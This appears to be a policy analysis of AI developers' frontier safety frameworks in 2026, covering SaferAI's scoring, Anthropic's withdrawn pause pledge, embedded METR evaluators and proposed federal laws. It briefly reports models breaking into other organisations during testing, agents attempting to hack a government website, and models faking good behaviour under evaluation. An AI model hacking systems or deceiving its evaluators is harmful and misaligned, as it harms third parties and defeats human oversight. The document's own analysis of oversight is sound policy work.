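A larger laboratory trial could measure several inputs at once by comparing four groups: one with the internet alone, one with an older AI model that anyone can download, one with a new model and its safeguards, and one with the new model and no safeguards. The results would show how much the new model adds over the internet alone and over the older model, and how much of that the safeguards remove. If about 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in Hong's trial, each group would need roughly 350 people to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A trial of about 1,400 people would be expensive, but it would cost far less than training a frontier model.

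No trial can measure how many people would attempt an attack. Developers could pool their records of banned accounts, and intelligence agencies could compare those records with what they know about people who have tried to obtain pathogens. This might narrow a hundredfold range of estimates to a tenfold one.

Cybercrime is the best test of whether a stated risk tolerance can work, because forecasters can find out within a year whether they were right. Developers and independent researchers could publish forecasts of losses from particular kinds of attack, then compare them with figures from insurers and the police. If the forecasts were usually within a factor of two or three, regulators would have good grounds to limit cyber risk directly. If they were still wrong by a factor of ten after several years, capability thresholds with wide safety margins would be better. The case for relying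 on numerical estimates would then be even weaker in biology, where attacks are much rarer.

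## Whether developers keep to their frameworks, and who checks

Until recently, developers mostly judged for themselves whether they were keeping to their own risk limits. Supporters of self-governance argue that developers know their models best and can change their rules faster than a legislature. Supporters of outside verification reply that a company has a conflict of interest when it judges its own product, and that most frameworks give the company a lot of discretion.

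Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares early company commitments to a minimum viable product, a basic first version released to find and fix its faults. He argues that research alone could take decades to produce mature risk management for AI, so companies should try imperfect rules now and keep improving them. Critics of a framework's rigour might do better to ask how often the company revises it and whether the company resolves the questions it left open.

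When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

The drawback of flexible rules is that outsiders often can't tell whether a company loosened one because it had learned something or because the rule would have delayed a launch.

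### How SaferAI scored 12 frameworks

SaferAI, a research organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, examined what the frameworks commit companies to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

The researchers also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Each of these practices is already in at least one developer's framework, so other developers would struggle to argue that they are impossible.

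| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Governance has the widest gap, possibly because companies can borrow good practice from older industries, though few have done so. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, and only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described such a role in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit.

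Nearly every framework had three other weaknesses. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified. None reached 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do, with few safeguards they could already use.

SaferAI's researchers also found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in the frameworks' language on major decisions, including whether to pause development. They conclude that the frameworks are better at helping a company learn than at helping outsiders hold it to account. Karnofsky might well agree, since he intended the early commitments as drafts. But legislators in California and elsewhere have since made the frameworks legally important.

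The researchers gave Anthropic 34% using criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades of practice, so the score doesn't mean that Anthropic does a third of what safety requires. They accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. They also relied on the framework by Campos and colleagues, and Campos and Papadatos helped write both papers. That framework depends on stated risk tolerances, so a company that prefers capability thresholds will lose marks partly because it disagrees with SaferAI about method.

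The researchers also warn that they scored documents, which may not reflect what companies do. A careless company with a well-written framework could outscore a careful company with a short one. The scoring was partly subjective, and it measured whether a commitment was present more than how good it was.

Anthropic has since replaced the policy that ranked first, and OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

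### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision is the best-known case of a developer loosening a commitment. The company had promised not to scale its models to a dangerous level without adequate safeguards, even if this meant pausing. Under version 3.0, it instead sets goals and publishes its reasons for thinking a model's benefits exceed its risks.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. If a careful developer stops while less careful ones carry on, it loses its influence and the public may be no safer. By the company's own account, which the blogger thezvi goes through in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the old policy had led to somewhat stronger safeguards at Anthropic, prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and influenced the laws in California and New York. But it hadn't produced agreement on how dangerous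 particular models were, especially in biology, and governments had moved slowly.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, supported the revision. He now thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and ambitious goals will work better.

Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the new policy. Oliver Habryka, whom thezvi quotes, called the old policy unworkable and said Anthropic was right to abandon it but should never have published it. He still wanted people to hold the company accountable. According to thezvi, others had relied on the promise, and breaking it will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another when they next try to coordinate. He also credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance rather than quietly altering the policy just before a release.

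This is a serious drawback. A pledge to pause is useful mainly because other people can plan around it. A rival might agree to wait if it believes Anthropic will wait too, and a legislator might decide that a law is less urgent. Both now have reason to trust the next pledge less, whoever makes it. Anthropic could reply that others can plan better around an honest statement of intent than around a promise it didn't expect to keep.

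### What companies may do when a rival is less careful

The old policy already said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

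Other companies wrote different versions:

- *OpenAI*, in its 2025 Preparedness Framework, allowed itself to adjust its requirements after a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It had to announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.
- *Google DeepMind*, in its framework of February 2025, said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.
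- *Anthropic*, under its new policy, is willing to pass a threshold first unless other developers have explicitly committed to hold back, as thezvi interprets it.

OpenAI's version is the strictest about timing because it requires an actual release, whereas Anthropic's old clause could take effect on a forecast. But OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival is weak if the rival has almost no safeguards. In that case, much depends on OpenAI's judgement that it isn't adding to the risk.

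SaferAI's researchers warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry. One developer might relax its safeguards because it believes a rival is about to release an unprotected model, and the rival might then cite this as its own reason to relax. Both could do this while following their frameworks exactly. Neither could be sure how strong the other's safeguards are, because each sees only what the other publishes, and each has a commercial interest in assuming they are weak. Independent evaluators with access to both companies would help.

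### What developers did in 2026

The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes companies as uneven in keeping their voluntary pledges. For example, by METR's count, six of the companies that promised to publish a framework under the Seoul commitments still hadn't done so.

Events in 2026 gave both sides better evidence. Supporters of outside verification can cite the Hugging Face breach in July, because OpenAI had one of the industry's most complete frameworks at the time.

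KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases in which models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into other organisations during testing. All four companies have frameworks with all nine of METR's elements, but the frameworks didn't prevent these accidents. This doesn't prove that the frameworks are useless, because these companies also have some of the most capable models and test them a lot, so they have more chances for such accidents.

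Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and then announced that Claude had broken into three organisations. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

Outsiders who detect an incident may also be unable to tell who caused it. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported in September that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. The agents' tactics resembled those of earlier agents that Transluce had traced to OpenAI, but the lab could not confidently attribute the new attempts to the company. Someone with access to OpenAI's internal records could presumably have determined whether the attempts came from its systems.

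#### Costly restraint

Supporters of self-governance can cite two decisions that no law required OpenAI to make. After the August slowdown, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. It then stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

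Anthropic followed on 30 November. It had paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The company is using the time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights against theft. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that it is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment.

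Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he argued that six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also called the company's delays costly. The shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), so investors seem not to have minded much. One day's share price is a poor measure of what a delay will cost, but the rise suggests that a public listing doesn't always push a company to hurry.

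Anthropic did all this nine months after withdrawing its pledge to pause. That supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without a binding promise.

The same events also show how much discretion developers have. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided when to stop, which work to stop and what would justify resuming. Anthropic announced its delay on the last day of the month training was supposed to begin, so outsiders couldn't have known beforehand that a decision was pending. They also couldn't easily confirm that paused work stayed paused.

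OpenAI has complained that it accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other developers were applying comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI gives this as a reason for common standards, but it also supports common checks, since a careful company needs some way to find out whether its rivals are careful too.

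### Who could check, and with what powers

Four kinds of outsider could check whether a developer keeps to its framework. They differ in what they can see, how much they depend on the developer, and whether they can stop a release.

| Who checks | What they can see | Independence | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing institute | Mainly the model, on terms the developer accepts | Public funding, but possible political pressure | None for the US center |
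| Paid auditor | Records and staff, as far as the audit requires | The developer is usually the customer | None |
| Embedded evaluator | Most of what an employee could see | No financial stake, but present by invitation | None, though they may publish |
| Regulator, such as the European Commission | Documents it demands and models it tests | Doesn't rely on the developer for money or permission | Yes |

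Suppose a developer promises to test every model for hacking ability before its staff use it, but skips the test for one model. A government institute that examines the finished model probably wouldn't notice, because a skipped test leaves no trace in the model. An auditor could find the gap in the company's records, but perhaps not until the next annual audit. An embedded evaluator might hear about it the same week and could publish a report. A regulator could order the developer to run the test, but only after learning that it was skipped.

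The best arrangement would therefore combine an evaluator's access with a regulator's powers. The federal examiners proposed in Washington come closest, but it is unclear whether they would have the authority to stop a release.

The Illinois law and the White House Accord will soon make auditors more common. If the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI sets auditors' qualifications, the developers that founded it would help choose the standards for their own auditors.

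### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are the newest of the four. Amodei committed Anthropic to using them in September 2026, and on 15 October the company announced that six METR employees had started. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Researchers had worried that AI companies could influence supposedly independent reviews by restricting what evaluators see and publish.

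Anthropic's employees may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment, except about customer data, legally privileged communications and details of model architecture. METR can publish its views on the company's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few categories fixed beforehand, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026).

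If Anthropic cut half of a report, METR couldn't reveal what was missing, but its right to comment would let it tell readers that the company had cut too much. Anthropic would then have to weigh that embarrassment against the benefit of hiding the material.

METR is the only evaluator at the top of Anthropic's three-level system. At the lowest level, organisations such as the biosecurity group SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture and has begun talks with others, including Hugging Face.

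Anthropic says that outside evaluators need enough expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong, for instance because a model is faking good behaviour. It says they also need financial and operational independence, access to information about training and safeguards as well as to the model, and freedom to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that evaluators can't own shares in the company. METR also prevents its other researchers from seeing the evaluation team's work, even if they work with Anthropic on something else.

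#### How far the access goes

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the promise to give evaluators employee-like access has been partly scaled back because companies want to protect their intellectual property. The main example is model architecture. Anthropic fears leaks, since evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it generally tries to share architectural details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. If a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, evaluators would need to know about the design to judge the risk.

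Six people also can't read everything, as Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports, and to miss whatever it doesn't reach. He would rather have the scheme than not, but he regards it as a pilot and wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable.

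Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits the parallel isn't perfect. Krell points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. Bank examiners also work for a regulator and can't be removed by the bank, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company invited them.

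OpenAI has promised a similar scheme, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators who worked at several companies could begin to answer OpenAI's question about whether its rivals apply comparable standards, if their confidentiality agreements let them compare the companies.

### The laws that companies propose

Developers increasingly say they want regulation, but they disagree about who should be able to stop them. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the public positions of five companies. Microsoft's position is from 2023 and may be out of date.

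| Company | Who would examine models | Power to stop a release | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new federal agency | Yes, for a significant risk of catastrophe | Yes, with safeguards such as assigning assessors at random |
| OpenAI | The existing federal testing center, with more resources | Not addressed | Yes, as a requirement in every state law |
| Google | A new body that industry funds and government supervises | No discretionary power; developers certify themselves | Yes, each year, at first on whether a company followed its own process |
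| Microsoft (2023) | A new regulator that licenses models and data centres | Yes, through the licence | As part of licensing |
| Meta | The government, with partly trained models and technical staff from the companies | No; Meta rejects review before release | Not mentioned |

Meta argues that delaying a release by even a month could cause the United States to lose its lead. Meta's alternative would give officials more time to find problems, because they would see a model during training rather than just before launch. But they would have to rely on Meta to act on any serious problem they found.

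#### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has made three proposals in six months that aren't fully consistent with each other. Its June *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) called for developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators, disclose results and incidents, and answer to the government.

In October, journalists obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with members of Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above the thresholds in California's SB 53 (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Department of Commerce could act, and only by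 asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

Suppose an outside evaluator concludes that a model could help someone make a biological weapon within weeks. The evaluator has 72 hours to tell the department, which must then prepare a case and persuade a judge that the danger is near. The developer could presumably release the model in the meantime. A court hearing protects companies from arbitrary officials, a reasonable concern after the export-control order that shut down Anthropic's own models. But a judge could issue a temporary order faster if the law required the developer to hold the release until the hearing.

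Developers could pay evaluators directly, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. That condition removes the most direct incentive to please the developer, but an evaluator may still want to be hired again the next year. Assigning evaluators to developers at random, which Anthropic has supported elsewhere, would address that problem better.

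The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, the company had said in June that states should keep full authority to legislate if there was no strong federal law. A spokesperson defended the draft, saying it would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

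#### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei went much further than the draft bill. He proposed that federal law should include:

1. risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, as well as before commercial release;
2. mandatory testing by government agencies or independent organisations, with power for the authorities to block unsafe models;
3. embedded evaluators with employee-like access;
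4. a waiting period, possibly of 60 to 90 days, before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor; and
5. safety thresholds that companies must meet before they make their models more capable.

He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he thinks companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He also conceded that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", though the company he heads did much to establish self-regulation.

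Anthropic has voluntarily adopted some of the principles, though sometimes in a weaker form. Its waiting period before using a new model for AI research is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei suggested for the law. The difference is consistent with his argument that companies can't realistically be much slower than their competitors unless a law slows everyone.

Critics doubt both the plan and the company. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that even the longer waiting periods are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a model will become, so a system that approves models one at a time could give official approval to companies that carry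 on as before. Amodei still opposes a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

The blogger thezvi supports mandatory risk assessments but worries that a company could write one that meets the legal requirements but reveals little. He notes that Anthropic already has a separate framework for California's law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Embedded evaluators could partly solve the problem of uninformative assessments, because they would know what the company had left out.

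Bullock praised the essay but was harsher about Anthropic than he had been in October. He said the only federal bill the company had backed was its own draft, which contained few of the essay's ideas. He also predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws. Amodei says he intends to make passing the principles into law one of his top priorities.

#### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

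OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. The first would concern whether a developer can still reliably monitor its model's behaviour.

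OpenAI suggests using *perplexity* alongside other tests to measure progress towards a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A lower value means better prediction, which generally goes with greater ability. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and covers a wider range of knowledge than a test on one subject, such as virology.

The proposal would be hard to enforce. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that companies' figures are difficult to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing the limit. OpenAI published its own figures, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. InfoCom also notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would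 play.

#### What Congress might pass

Senate negotiators had already discussed giving the government stronger powers than most companies want. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal rules are in place.

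The FRONTIER Act may become the first real test of Amodei's intentions. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill in November so that it would override only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hadn't agreed to the changes, which overlap with several of Amodei's principles. Bullock has said he would start to see Anthropic as a good actor again if it put significant resources behind a strong bill of this kind.
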